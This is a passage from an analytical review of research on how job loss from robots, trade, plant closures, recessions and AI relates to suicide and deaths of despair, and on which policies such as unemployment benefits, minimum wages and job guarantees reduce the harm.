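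They estimated that suicides rose by 0.34 deaths per 100,000, or 2.3%, with an interval from about −1.0 to 1.7, so the data are compatible with anything from a 7% fall to a 12% rise. They had suicide figures for only 542 counties, which makes this estimate less precise than the others and leaves out many small places. The result doesn't contradict the rise that O'Brien and colleagues found, because an effect limited to middle-aged men in manufacturing areas could easily disappear in an average for everyone.

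### Germany and China

German industry installed far more robots than American industry, but Gihleb and colleagues found no sign that the robots harmed mental health there. They followed 6,228 people from 1994 to 2016 and measured each person's exposure to robots by the industry they worked in at the start. As robots increased, people became less likely to report a disability, and their satisfaction with work and life did not change significantly.

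Gihleb and colleagues think the main reason is that German workers mostly kept their jobs. They rely on research by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, who found that new service jobs made up for the lost manufacturing jobs, and that exposed workers whom firms retrained were less likely than others to become unemployed. German manufacturing shrank mainly because young people started their careers in other industries. If this explanation is right, robots are harmful when people lose jobs to them, and a country can adopt many robots without much harm if firms retrain workers and other industries are hiring.

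But the German data could miss some of the harm. The main sample includes only people who were already in the survey in 1994, so it leaves out most of the young people who might have taken factory jobs ten years later. Gihleb and colleagues measured psychological strain with a score for each occupation, which does not record how individual workers felt. They also had no data on causes of death, so they could not study suicide. They acknowledge that Ana Abeliansky and Matthias Beulmann, using similar German data but a different method, found that mental health declined as robot exposure rose. Part of the apparent contrast between Germany and the United States may come from differences in method and in the outcomes measured.

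*Industrial robots and worker health in China* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) matched a national survey from 2010 to 2022 with estimates of robot use in 285 cities. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot use lowered manufacturing workers' mental health by 0.0047 points on a scale from 1 to 4. This is about 0.2% of the average score, which is too small to matter in practice. Mental health improved by a similarly small amount among workers in other industries. Yuan and Wang report that these differences are statistically significant, which is surprising with only about 9,000 manufacturing observations, so the reported precision may be too high.

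The effects on general health were larger. With one standard deviation more robots, the share of manufacturing workers who said their health was no worse than a year earlier fell by 2.1 percentage points, from an average of 81%. The share fell almost as much among other workers, by 1.9 points, which suggests that the effects spread beyond the factories or that something else was changing in the same cities. Yuan and Wang did not study suicide or self-harm.

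### Imports from China

Factories can also lose work to foreign competitors. In October 2000, Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations. The United States already charged low tariffs on Chinese goods, but it had to renew the low rates every year, and without renewal they would have jumped to the very high rates of the 1930 Smoot-Hawley Act. Removing that threat made it much safer for American firms to buy from China or move production there.

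Pierce and Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, compared how death rates changed in more and less exposed counties after US trade policy changed in 2000. They measured each county's exposure by the gap between the low and the high tariff for the goods its workers made, with a larger gap meaning more exposure. Fatal drug overdoses rose more in the more exposed counties, specifically among white people, and the rise coincided with worsening employment and more people claiming disability insurance. Death rates had not been diverging before the policy changed, which makes it more likely that the policy was the cause.

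In an earlier draft, Pierce and Schott reported that suicide also rose in exposed counties. One early version estimated the difference between a highly exposed county and a much less exposed one at 4% of the average suicide rate, concentrated among white men. At that stage, the suicide result held up better than the overdose result when they controlled for other county characteristics. But the abstract of the published article mentions only overdoses. A result this important would probably have stayed in the abstract if it had survived the later checks, although abstracts don't include every finding. The early figure is therefore weak evidence of an effect on suicide.

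### Car plants and coal mines

A closure has a definite date, so researchers can compare a place before and after it. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) compared American manufacturing counties where a car assembly plant closed between 1999 and 2016 with counties where the plants stayed open. Five years after a closure, the yearly rate of opioid overdose deaths was about 8.6 per 100,000 adults higher in the counties that had lost a plant.

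The effect on opioid deaths took years to appear, whereas the increase in suicide among displaced Danish men was largest in the year of the closure. The largest rise in overdoses was among white men aged 18 to 34, many of whom were too young to have spent long at the plant. Both facts suggest that the loss of future opportunities in the county mattered as well as the shock of dismissal. Because the study was about opioid deaths, it is not evidence on suicide.

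Poor health can last long after an industry leaves, as it did in the British coalfields. *Health and mass unemployment events* (Davies, Homolova and colleagues, 2018), a review of research on large closures, cites a British study of former mining areas. In that study, the odds of being in less than good health were 1.24 times as high 10 to 20 years after coal mines closed, and the odds of having a long-term limiting illness were 1.39 times as high.

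Coal mining damages the lungs and joints, so former mining areas might have had more illness even if the mines had stayed open. Davies and colleagues note that most studies of this kind did not control for earlier health or for habits such as smoking. The coalfield figures also cover illness, not suicide. The review includes one result on self-harm, from a different closure. Eight years later, hospital admissions for self-harm were 2.47 times as common among the displaced workers, with a wide interval from 1.04 to 5.89.

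The interviews help explain why the effects spread. People described the loss of a shared identity, and a person involved with the closure of the Corus steelworks at Ebbw Vale in Wales spoke of "the heart ripped out of the community". People who were already unemployed could also lose out, because they suddenly had to compete for jobs with hundreds of experienced workers and did not qualify for the help those workers received.

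### Deaths of despair or drug deaths?

The most influential explanation for these findings comes from Anne Case and Angus Deaton. In 2015 they showed that the death rate among white Americans aged 45 to 54 had been rising since the late 1990s, after decades of decline. The increase was mainly among people without a college degree and came mostly from drug, alcohol and suicide deaths, which they later called deaths of despair. *Deaths of despair in England, 2014–2022* summarizes their argument that factory work disappeared, wages stagnated and working-class people lost status, and that these disadvantages built up over people's lives until many lost hope and purpose.

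The main objection is that drugs explain the rise in deaths better than despair does. American doctors prescribed far more opioids from the late 1990s, and dealers later sold stronger illegal ones. On this view, an equally unhappy person was much more likely to die in 2015 than in 1995 because more dangerous drugs were available.

Ruhm (2018), in *Deaths of Despair or Drug Problems?*, tested the two explanations by comparing changes in drug deaths with changes in economic conditions in American counties between 1999 and 2015. Drug deaths rose more where the economy had declined, but the relationship was weak, and other differences between the counties explained most of it. Economic change accounted for less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths. Deaths also rose at different times in different groups, in ways that fit changes in which drugs were available and how much they cost.

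Case and Deaton could reply that Ruhm's test starts too late. They argue that the decline began in the 1970s and affected people throughout their lives, so a county that had lost its steelworks by 1985 might have a stable economy after 1999 and still have many deaths. This is a fair point, but it makes their thesis harder to test, because almost any pattern of deaths could reflect some earlier decline.

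The two sides disagree more about emphasis than about the numbers. O'Brien and colleagues attribute 12% of the rise in overdose deaths to robots, and Ruhm attributes less than 10% to economic conditions. The periods and methods differ, but both estimates imply that economic decline adds to drug deaths and that most of the rise came from something else. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* also finds relatively good evidence that losing work opportunities increases overdose deaths, which is compatible with drug supply mattering more overall.

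The importance of opioid supply and economic decline may also vary by place. In *The Contributions of Socioeconomic and Opioid Supply Factors to Geographic Variation*, economic distress was a key predictor of drug deaths among white Americans in rural areas, and exposure to opioids was a key predictor in cities. Venkataramani and colleagues found that robots raised overdose deaths more in states where doctors prescribed fewer opioids, the opposite of what we would expect if the effect depended on a plentiful supply of prescription drugs.

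Most other rich countries lost factory jobs too. *Despair is Not Hopelessness* reports that suicide rates in most of Europe have been stable or have fallen slightly over the past decade. Deaths of despair have become less common in Italy, according to a January 2026 study, *The decline of 'Deaths of Despair' in Italy*. Losing industry therefore does not have to lead to a rise in these deaths. But the comparison does not show whether Europe avoided one because it had fewer opioids or because it protected workers better.

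### What remains for suicide alone

Drug deaths make up so much of "deaths of despair" that the combined total is a poor measure of suicide. In 2023, about 105,000 Americans died from drug overdoses, 48,000 from alcohol-related causes and 50,000 by suicide, according to *Despair is Not Hopelessness*. In 1999, the CDC counted about 16,800 overdose deaths and 29,200 suicides. Overdose deaths therefore rose sixfold, while suicides rose by about 70%, or about 40% after allowing for population growth. A study of deaths of despair could find a large effect even if suicide had not changed.

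| Study | Places and years | Deaths from drugs or alcohol | Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, O'Brien and colleagues | US counties, 1993–2007 | Overdoses rose among men and women | Rose among men aged 30 to 54 in manufacturing counties |
| Robots, Gihleb and colleagues | US commuting zones, 2005–2011 | Rose by 10.5%, but the measure is doubtful | Rose by 2.3%, with an interval from −7% to 12% |
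| Imports, Pierce and Schott | US counties, before and after 2000 | Overdoses rose among white people | Rose in early drafts but missing from the published abstract |
| Car plants, Venkataramani and colleagues | US manufacturing counties, 1999–2016 | Opioid overdoses rose | Not the subject of the study |

The estimate for middle-aged men in manufacturing counties is the best evidence here that industrial decline raised suicide rates across whole communities. It fits findings on displaced Danish, Swedish and Finnish workers. But neither Gihleb and colleagues nor the published abstract on trade provides independent support for it, and a single result from one research team is limited evidence.

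*Ecological factors associated with suicide mortality among non-Hispanic whites* compares 704 American commuting zones by the share of workers in manufacturing. A share one standard deviation higher was associated with suicide mortality that was 7% lower among men, 12% lower among women aged 20 to 64, and 16% lower among women aged 65 or over.

Factory jobs themselves are unlikely to explain the difference. Men hold most of these jobs, and very few women over 65 have one, yet the association is strongest for these women. Manufacturing areas may have closer families, better pensions or more stable communities, and industry may have helped to create some of these advantages. These areas may also differ in ways unrelated to jobs. Comparing places that have always been different gives weaker evidence than following the same places as they lose jobs, as the studies of robots and imports did.

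### Partners, children and neighbors

The best evidence on families comes from Finland, where registers link people to their partners. *In Sickness and in Health* (Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, 2021) follows workers who lost their jobs when plants closed in the recession of the early 1990s, along with their partners, for 20 years. It compares these workers with others who kept their jobs and with others who lost theirs later.

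For every 10,000 men who lost their jobs, there were 24 additional deaths in the first five years, 14 among the men and 10 among their partners. After 20 years there were 110 additional deaths, 40% of them among partners. Most research on job loss counts only deaths among the workers, so by this estimate it leaves out that 40%. When a woman lost her job, neither her own risk of death nor her partner's changed.

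These are deaths from all causes, and the displaced men were particularly likely to die of heart disease. The men and their partners also had more mental health problems than couples in which the man kept his job. Partners may therefore face some additional risk of suicide, but the figure of 10 deaths does not show how many were suicides, if any.

Overwork is an unlikely explanation for the additional deaths among partners, who hardly increased their working hours. Losing a husband can raise a woman's risk of death, but this accounted for little of the effect. Lost family income was related to mortality and explained about a quarter of the additional deaths among the men. That is close to the third that lost income appeared to explain in survey data on unemployment and mental health, though the outcomes differ.

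Gathmann and colleagues found that displaced men in traditional couples, where the man was the main earner, had a smaller increase in health problems than displaced men in other couples, even though main earners lose their role as provider as well as their income. Differences in lost income did not explain this. The researchers suggest that clear roles within a family may protect people's health, but the two kinds of couple may also have differed in ways the registers don't record.

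Qualitative research describes strain on workers' partners that death records do not show. Davies and colleagues cite studies of Welsh miners' wives, who kept their families together after the pits closed and received little support themselves. In Germany, the partners of workers who lost their jobs in plant closures were about as distressed as the workers.

Job losses may also affect teenagers. *Effects of Statewide Job Losses on Adolescent Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Gassman-Pines, Ananat and Gibson-Davis, 2014) combined American school surveys from 1997 to 2009 with records of job losses in each state. When 1% of a state's working-age population lost their jobs, the share of girls who reported suicidal thoughts or plans in the following year rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. Black teenagers also reported more suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts after job losses. The study found no effect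 on boys overall, or on white or Hispanic teenagers.

These increases are too large to come only from teenagers whose own parents lost work. If 1% of adults lose their jobs, roughly 2% of teenagers with two working parents have a parent who lost one. It is not credible that practically all of these teenagers started having suicidal thoughts because of the job loss, as a rise of 2 to 3 points would require. Either job losses also worry young people whose parents are still employed, or something else got worse in the same states at the same time. The surveys measured thoughts and behavior that teenagers reported, not deaths.

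### Who died in the counties that lost work?

The same difficulty affects every comparison between places. If suicide rises in a county that has lost jobs, the county's rate does not show whether the people who died were the ones who lost jobs. They might have been laid-off workers' partners, neighbors who kept their jobs, or people who had been out of work for years. Assuming that they were the ones who lost jobs is an example of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups.

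A rough calculation suggests that displaced workers cannot account for most of the additional deaths that O'Brien and colleagues found in their robot study. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers reduces the share of people with a job by about 0.2 percentage points, or 200 people in every 100,000. O'Brien and colleagues found eight additional deaths a year per 100,000 middle-aged men. If all eight were among 200 men who lost their work, those men's annual risk of death would have risen from about 0.5% to about 4.5%.

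Research on plant closures does not suggest an effect this large. In Denmark, losing a job in a closure raised men's risk of death by a little over a third over four years. With an effect of that size, about 4,000 men in every 100,000 would have to lose their jobs to produce eight additional deaths a year, which is 20 times as many as the fall in employment implies. The true number was certainly higher than 200 in every 100,000, because the net figure leaves out men who found other work and because robots affected middle-aged men more than most people. But it is unlikely to have been 20 times higher.

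So either most of the additional deaths were among people who had not lost a job to a robot, or the method attributes to robots some harm that had another cause, and both could be true. Robots also lowered wages for many people who were still employed, and a county with less money to spend can support fewer shops, clinics and clubs. But counties that made cars had other problems in these years, and using European robot data does not separate all of them from the effect of automation.

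Migration can also change a county's suicide rate without changing anyone's risk. In a hypothetical county of 100,000 adults, half have an annual suicide risk of 10 in 100,000 and half have a risk of 30 in 100,000, so the county's rate is 20 per 100,000. If the factory closes and 20,000 of the lower-risk people leave, the rate rises to 22.5, an increase of 12.5%. That is larger than most of the effects in the studies of robots and imports. Young and healthy people are generally the most able to move, so some of the measured harm in declining places may be due to their departure.

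Comparisons between individuals have the opposite weakness. In a closure study, the comparison group may include people who live near the closed plant and whose health also suffered from the town's decline. The difference between the groups will then be smaller than the actual harm from the closure.

Registers like those in Finland solve much of this problem because they link each death to the person's work history and address. American death certificates record a person's usual occupation but not whether they had recently lost a job.

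## What reduces the harm: income support, new work and shared unemployment

Suicides rose after Danish plant closures despite existing protections, though the protections may have kept the rise smaller. American studies suggest that higher benefits and higher pay prevent some suicides. The evidence for job programs is weaker, and trials of cash or guaranteed jobs have been too small to show whether these measures reduce deaths.

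### Unemployment benefits

Each American state sets its own maximum weekly unemployment benefit, so researchers can compare what happens after similar layoffs under different limits. In 2010 the maximum was $200 in Alabama and $721 in Massachusetts. Hill, Regmi and Swensen (2026), in *The Mitigating Effects of Unemployment Insurance on Short-Run Mortality*, combined these limits with quarterly records of layoffs and deaths in 3,071 counties from 1995 to 2010. They defined a mass layoff as at least 50 workers from one private employer claiming benefits within five weeks. They measured the suicide rate among people aged 25 to 54, which averaged 3.8 deaths per 100,000 each quarter.

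The researchers adjusted for each county's usual suicide rate, for national changes from quarter to quarter, and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year. In their main model, the change in the suicide rate in the quarter after a mass layoff is 0.23 deaths per 100,000 minus 0.06 for every $100 of maximum weekly benefit. Each extra $100 a week offsets just over a quarter of the rise the model estimates with no benefit.

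The rise of 0.23, or 6%, applies to a county in a state that pays no benefits, and no such state exists. The table gives the model's estimates at other benefit levels.

| Maximum weekly benefit | Change in suicides per 100,000 in the next quarter | Change as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.23 | +6% |
| $200 (Alabama, 2010) | +0.11 | +3% |
| $354 (average over the period) | +0.02 | +0.5% |
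| $721 (Massachusetts, 2010) | −0.20 | −5% |

At the average benefit, the estimated rise is almost zero, but a county's suicide rate is too blunt a measure to show that ordinary American benefits already cancel nearly all of the effect. If they did, the premise that protections do not cancel it would be false. In quarters with a mass layoff, about 113 of every 100,000 residents lost their jobs in one. If Classen and Dunn's estimate of one additional suicide for every 4,200 men applied to all of them, the county's rate would rise by only about 0.06, which this study could not distinguish from zero. The last row implies that layoffs in Massachusetts prevented suicides, which they surely did not, so the straight-line model probably exaggerates what the highest benefits can do.

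The timing supports a causal interpretation. Suicides rose in the quarter after the layoffs and then returned to normal, with no rise before the layoffs or in the same quarter. The effect was clearest among men, white people, people aged 45 to 54 and residents of urban counties. Longer-lasting benefits also reduced suicides after layoffs between 2008 and 2010, when some states extended them from 26 weeks to as many as 99.

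In one of the checks, however, cancer deaths also appeared to rise after layoffs, by about 4% in a county without benefits, and higher benefits appeared to offset that rise too. Hill and colleagues traced the result mostly to lung cancer and suggest that it may be due to chance, or that stress may hasten death among people who are already very ill. Some other difference between states with high and low benefits could also be affecting deaths after layoffs, and it could affect the suicide result as well.

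Neither layoffs nor benefits had a clear effect on overdose deaths. An earlier study by Wu and Evangelist, which used yearly instead of quarterly data, found that benefits reduced opioid deaths after layoffs. Both results could be right if addiction takes longer than a few months to become fatal. Opioid deaths also took years to rise after car plants closed.

*Do Generous Unemployment Benefit Programs Reduce Suicide Rates?* (Cylus, Glymour and Avendano, 2014) used US state-level data from 1968 to 2008. Each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with 0.16 more suicides per 100,000 people aged 20 to 64, against an average of 20.2. When benefits were 10% higher, the associated increase was about 0.05 smaller. But in separate analyses of men and women, it was only about 0.02 smaller for men and 0.01 smaller for women, and both estimates could be due to chance. A combined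 estimate would normally fall between the two, so 0.05 is probably too high.

Kaufman, Livingston and Komro (2020) looked at the share of unemployed people who received benefits and also found only small effects. According to the review *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, research on benefits and suicide is still limited, but it suggests that benefits protect against suicide.

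Cylus and colleagues think higher benefits are probably an inefficient way to prevent suicide, because unemployment accounts for only a small share of all suicides. Hill and colleagues disagree. They estimate that an extra $100 a week would cost the average county about $6 million a year and prevent about one death. The US government values preventing a death at about $7 million, so they argue that preventing deaths alone justifies the cost. Their calculation overstates the benefit by assuming a mass layoff in every quarter, but it also overstates the cost by assuming that every claimant would receive the full $100. Most of the $6 million is a transfer from taxpayers to unemployed people, so the cost to society is much smaller.

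Many people who lose work to AI would not qualify for these benefits. American unemployment insurance generally covers employees with a recent work history, so it normally excludes freelance illustrators and graduates who cannot find a first job. Even among people who qualify, only about two-thirds claim benefits, according to Cylus and colleagues.

### Raising the pay of people in work

Unemployment benefits don't help someone who keeps a job at lower pay. The closest evidence on that situation comes from *Can Labor Market Policies Reduce Deaths of Despair?* (Dow, Godøy and colleagues, 2020), which studies the minimum wage and the earned income tax credit, a payment through the tax system that goes mostly to working parents. Both policies raise the incomes of low-paid American workers, and states raised both at different times between 1999 and 2017.

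Among adults with no education beyond high school, a 10% higher minimum wage reduced suicides by 2.7%, and a 10% higher tax credit reduced them by 3.0%. These figures exclude a smaller group of suicides, which the researchers analyzed separately and found no clear effect on. The researchers estimate that raising both the minimum wage and the tax credit by 10% would prevent more than 700 suicides a year. Neither policy reduced deaths from drugs or alcohol.

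The timing is consistent with higher income reducing suicide. Suicides fell in the year the minimum wage rose. After a new state tax credit, the main fall came a year later, when workers received their first larger refund. Neither policy affected suicide among college graduates, who rarely earn the minimum wage or qualify for the credit, and neither affected cancer deaths. These results make it less likely that something else was improving health in the same states.

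The size of the effect is harder to believe, because only some of the people in this group earn close to the minimum wage. If one in ten people in the group got a raise, those workers' suicide risk would have to fall by 27% to reduce the whole group's rate by 2.7%. That is a large drop for a 10% raise, though a raise can also help a worker's family. The true effect may be smaller than the estimate.

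For people whose skills lose value, the study suggests that restoring part of their pay would help even if their work stayed the same. That supports Fryer's view that money matters. But a minimum wage does not help freelancers whose clients halve their rates, and someone with no earnings receives no tax credit.

In Brazil, people who received cash from Bolsa Família, the national program for poor families, died by suicide about half as often as similar people who did not. Among those aged 25 to 59, the rates were 6.8 and 13.4 per 100,000, according to *Relationship between the Bolsa Família national cash transfer programme and suicide incidence*. The researchers matched the two groups on recorded characteristics. But the program favors families with children, who may differ in unrecorded ways, so the payments may not explain the whole gap.

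### Job programs and the limits of a generous state

European governments also fund training, subsidized jobs and job-search help to get unemployed people back to work. In a 2009 study of 26 European Union countries from 1970 to 2007, David Stuckler and colleagues reported that this spending weakened the link between unemployment and suicide. According to the review *Mental health outcomes in times of economic recession*, they found that each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with 0.79% more suicides among people under 65. They estimated that every $10 per person spent on job programs reduced that figure by 0.038 percentage points. At that rate, a country would need to spend about $200 per person a year to eliminate the link.

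A later study by Aaron Reeves and colleagues found a weaker effect in 24 European countries. Among men, each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with 0.94% more suicides, and each $10 of spending per person reduced this by 0.026 percentage points, according to *The Impact of Economic Recessions on Depression, Anxiety, and Trauma-Related Disorders*. At that rate, removing the association entirely would cost about $360 per person. The two studies cover overlapping sets of countries, so they do not independently confirm each other.

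The main objection to both estimates is that they depend on comparisons between countries. Countries that spend heavily on job programs also tend to have strong health systems, low poverty and high trust between people. Reeves and colleagues found that the link between unemployment and suicide was also weaker where more people trusted others. Some of the apparent effect of job programs may therefore come from living in a more cohesive country.

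Spending is also a poor measure of how generous a program is. Stuckler and colleagues found that cash benefits did not weaken the link between unemployment and suicide. Cylus and colleagues objected that total spending on benefits rises when more people are unemployed, even if each person receives the same amount, so a study that relies on total spending could miss a real effect. Spending on job programs also depends on how many people need them, which could bias the estimated effect of those programs in either direction.

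Danish unemployment insurance replaces a large share of a low-paid worker's wages, and the government spends heavily on job programs, yet plant closures still raised men's mortality over the following twenty years. Mortality rose more after American layoffs, so the Danish system may have prevented many other deaths.

Evidence from the Netherlands, which also has generous benefits, is mixed. Bloemen and colleagues found that losing a job when a firm closed raised the risk of dying within two years by 34%. But Been and colleagues found more signs that health improved than that it worsened shortly after an unexpected job loss. They suggest that losing a stressful job can be good for some people if benefits keep them from worrying about money.

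### Recessions

Total deaths usually fall in a recession, even though many people lose their jobs. The economist Christopher Ruhm showed this for American states in 2000, and Dow and colleagues note that suicide was an exception. *The association of COVID-19 employment shocks with suicide and safety net use* reports that suicides rose by about 1.3% when a state's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point. Ruhm later found that the fall in total deaths had weakened.

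A 1.3% rise in suicides for each additional point of unemployment is plausible. An additional point means one more unemployed person for every 100 in the labor force. If all the additional suicides were among these people, their risk would have to be about 2.3 times as high as before, or somewhat higher if the rate also counts children and retirees. That is close to the estimates for people who lose their jobs. The review that summarizes Stuckler's results also cites a European study in which one more point of unemployment went with 34% more suicides. This increase is too high to reflect job loss alone, because the newly unemployed would need 35 times the usual risk.

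Total deaths and suicides moved in different directions during the Great Recession, which began in December 2007. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues compared American areas that the recession hit hard with areas that it hit less. They estimated that it reduced the annual death rate by 2.3%, and that this reduction lasted at least ten years. About three-quarters of the deaths it prevented were among older people, most of whom were not working. Cleaner air explained a substantial part of the effect, because factories and traffic produce less pollution when the economy shrinks.

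Suicide did rise in these years. *The Re-Emerging Suicide Crisis in the U.S.* (Marcotte and Hansen, 2023) concludes that economic hardship from the Great Recession played an important part in the increase among middle-aged Americans. Research described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2024) found that state suicide rates closely followed wages, unemployment and poverty. But suicide rates kept rising long after the recession ended, so unemployment cannot be the whole explanation.

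Suicide rates do not rise in every downturn. Sweden's kept falling in the early 1990s while unemployment rose severalfold. But Eliason and Storrie found a higher risk of suicide among Swedish men who had lost their jobs in closures shortly before that, so a falling national rate can hide harm to the people who lose work.

Total deaths might not fall if AI caused the unemployment. In a recession, lower output causes both job losses and cleaner air. If AI replaced workers while output kept growing, unemployment could rise without any fall in pollution. Less commuting might still prevent some road deaths, but past recessions give little reason to expect that lives saved elsewhere would make up for the harm to displaced workers.

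### The pandemic

Unemployment in the United States rose from under 5% to almost 15% in April 2020, yet suicides fell by about 3% that year. Jane Pirkis and colleagues found no general rise in suicides in data from 21 countries during the first months of the pandemic.

Large income support is one possible reason. The US government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July 2020, so most claimants could receive more than they had earned at work. It also extended benefits to freelancers, who are not normally covered. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity, suggests that expanded benefits, food assistance and tax credits may have offset the effect of unemployment on suicide. American suicides returned to about their earlier level in 2021, as much of this support was ending.

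We cannot tell from the pandemic how much of the protection came from income support. Nearly four in five unemployed Americans in April 2020 were on temporary layoff and expected their employers to call them back. The cause of the job losses was also obvious, so few people would have blamed themselves. People who lose their jobs to AI usually do not expect to get them back.

Early Canadian figures show an even larger fall, probably in large part because officials had not yet registered all the deaths. *Suicide reduction in Canada during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the rate fell from 10.82 to 7.34 per 100,000 in the year from March 2020, while average unemployment rose from 5.7% in 2019 to 9.5% in 2020. The researchers counted 2,790 deaths, but Statistics Canada later reported over 3,800 for the calendar year 2020.

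Japan was an exception. Suicides there rose in 2020 after falling for a decade, although unemployment rose by less than a percentage point. *The association of COVID-19 employment shocks with suicide and safety net use* estimates that, in the worst month, a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with 37% more suicides. For newly unemployed people to account for all of that, their suicide risk would have to be about 38 times the usual, so most of the increase must have had other causes, such as isolation or strain at home.

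### When many people are out of work at once

Losing a job may be easier to bear when many other people have lost theirs. In *Misery Needs Company*, Lee and Pescosolido (2024) tested this idea by combining records of every suicide in certain US states with census survey data on living people in the same places. One dataset covers 37 states in 2016 and 2017, and the other covers 16 states from 2005 to 2017.

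In the 37 states, the annual suicide rate was 32.9 per 100,000 among unemployed people and 19.1 per 100,000 among employed people. The gap was much smaller where unemployment was common. Counties with an unemployment rate one standard deviation higher had about 21 fewer suicides per 100,000 unemployed people. Employed people also had a lower suicide rate where more people had jobs, but the difference was only about 4 per 100,000.

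When the national unemployment rate was six percentage points higher, there were about 14 fewer suicides per 100,000 unemployed people, and local unemployment mattered less. Lee and Pescosolido call this a "sameness" effect. In their explanation, people who are out of work when almost everyone else has a job are likely to see it as a personal failure. When many others are also out of work, they feel less stigma and are more likely to blame the economy. They may also find it easier to make friends who are free during the day.

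Some earlier evidence supports this idea. Brand and colleagues found that men became more depressed after layoffs than after plant closures, perhaps because in a layoff the employer chooses whom to dismiss. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Suicide and Unemployment in Mexico* reports that in Ireland, unemployment was more strongly associated with suicide in the boom years from 2001 to 2006 than in the late 1990s, when more people were out of work.

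But selection would produce the same pattern. Suppose that in every county, illness keeps 1.5% of the workforce unemployed. Their suicide rate is 50 per 100,000, and everyone else's is 20. Where unemployment is 3%, half of unemployed people are ill, and the average rate among unemployed people is 35. Where unemployment is 9%, only a sixth are ill, and the average is 25. The gap between unemployed and employed people narrows from 15 to 5, although nobody's risk depends on how many of their neighbors are unemployed. Martikainen and colleagues explained the smaller gap in mortality during Finland's recession this way. Lee and Pescosolido adjusted for physical health problems and education, but not for mental illness, because unemployment can also cause it.

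The way the study identifies unemployed people could also exaggerate the effect. It uses the occupation on the death certificate for people who died, but a survey for living people, which counts them as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If some certificates list people as unemployed who had stopped looking, the study will count too many deaths among unemployed people. That error matters most where few people are unemployed, so it would make their suicide rate look highest there.

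Such errors appear to be common. The study reports a suicide rate of only 7.5 per 100,000 among people outside the labor force, although this group includes people too ill to work. Death certificates often list the former occupations of retired and disabled people, so the study may have counted many of them as employed.

Taken literally, the national result also conflicts with other research. It implies that six more points of unemployment would reduce the suicide rate among unemployed people from about 33 to about 19, the same as the rate among employed people. Mass unemployment would then add no suicides among those out of work, and suicides would hardly rise in recessions, but Ruhm and others find that they do rise. The sameness effect may be real, but it is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

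If AI displaces only a few occupations while the rest of the economy does well, the sameness effect implies that each displaced person faces a greater risk. A translator who loses her job while her friends are getting raises may conclude that she failed to adapt. Lee and Pescosolido suggest that people who lose jobs to automation may feel this way. But experiments by Granulo and colleagues suggest that being replaced by a machine hurts self-esteem less than being replaced by another person.

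If AI displaces many people at once, there may be less stigma, but finding another job would be harder, and governments would have to pay benefits to more people with less wage income to tax. The total number of additional deaths could rise even if the risk to each displaced person fell. For example, if 1% of workers lost their jobs and each faced 20 additional deaths per 100,000, there would be 0.2 additional deaths for every 100,000 workers. If 10% lost their jobs and each faced half that additional risk, there would be 1.0.

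It also matters whom people compare themselves with. Lee and Pescosolido measured unemployment in counties and local labor markets, but an illustrator may compare herself mainly with other illustrators, many of whom she knows only online. If so, she might feel less alone when illustrators in general are losing work, even if local unemployment is low. The study did not measure unemployment by occupation, so it cannot test this.

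### Cash or a job

A guaranteed income and a guaranteed job are the two most ambitious proposals for helping people who lose work to AI. Researchers have recently tested both.

The American research organization OpenResearch ran one of the largest trials of a guaranteed income. From late 2020, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvements disappeared, and by the second year the results ruled out even small gains in mental health. The payments also led people to work a little over an hour less per week.

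The review by Chan and colleagues left out this kind of evidence, which supports their doubt that money alone is enough. But the trial did not test replacing lost wages, because many of the participants had jobs and the payments were too small to live on. Fryer could also object, as with the payments in the Rohingya camps, that the income was temporary, though the improvement lasted for only one year of the three.

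The job guarantee took place in Marienthal, the town where Jahoda and her colleagues had studied unemployment in the 1930s. From October 2020, the Austrian employment service offered a paid job to every resident who had been out of work for a year or more. Some took subsidized jobs with existing employers, and others worked in a new social enterprise on tasks such as gardening and renovation. People could refuse the offer and keep their benefits.

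The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the program by choosing at random which participants would start first and by comparing participants with unemployed people in similar towns. Participants had more income and security, and reported gains in status, time structure, social contact and collective purpose, which are four of Jahoda's five latent benefits. Their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply.

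The Marienthal program gave people both work and higher incomes, so we cannot tell which helped. The experiment in the Rohingya camps tested work and cash separately and found that work relieved depression more than the same amount of cash did. Together, these results suggest that a job improves unemployed people's well-being more than cash does, at least when they want to work and the job is voluntary. But the results come from very different places, and Marienthal had only a few dozen participants.

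None of these trials was large enough to show whether cash or a job prevents suicide, and none offered work to people whose occupation had disappeared. A translator who took a gardening job in a program like Marienthal's would regain colleagues, a routine and a wage, but not the work she trained for.

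## How job loss from AI compares with earlier job loss

The evidence on factory closures, robots and imports applies to AI only if AI is taking people's work and if losing work to AI resembles those earlier losses. As of late 2026, there is good evidence that employers are hiring fewer young people into occupations whose tasks AI can do. It is less clear how much of this decline is due to AI, and few established workers seem to have lost their jobs to it. The typical person affected may therefore be a graduate who cannot find a first job, a group the factory closure studies did not cover.

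### Who has lost work so far

There is no sign yet of mass unemployment. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment was only 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

The most detailed evidence on particular groups comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. Their main sample covers the 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees of firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure and measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

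| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
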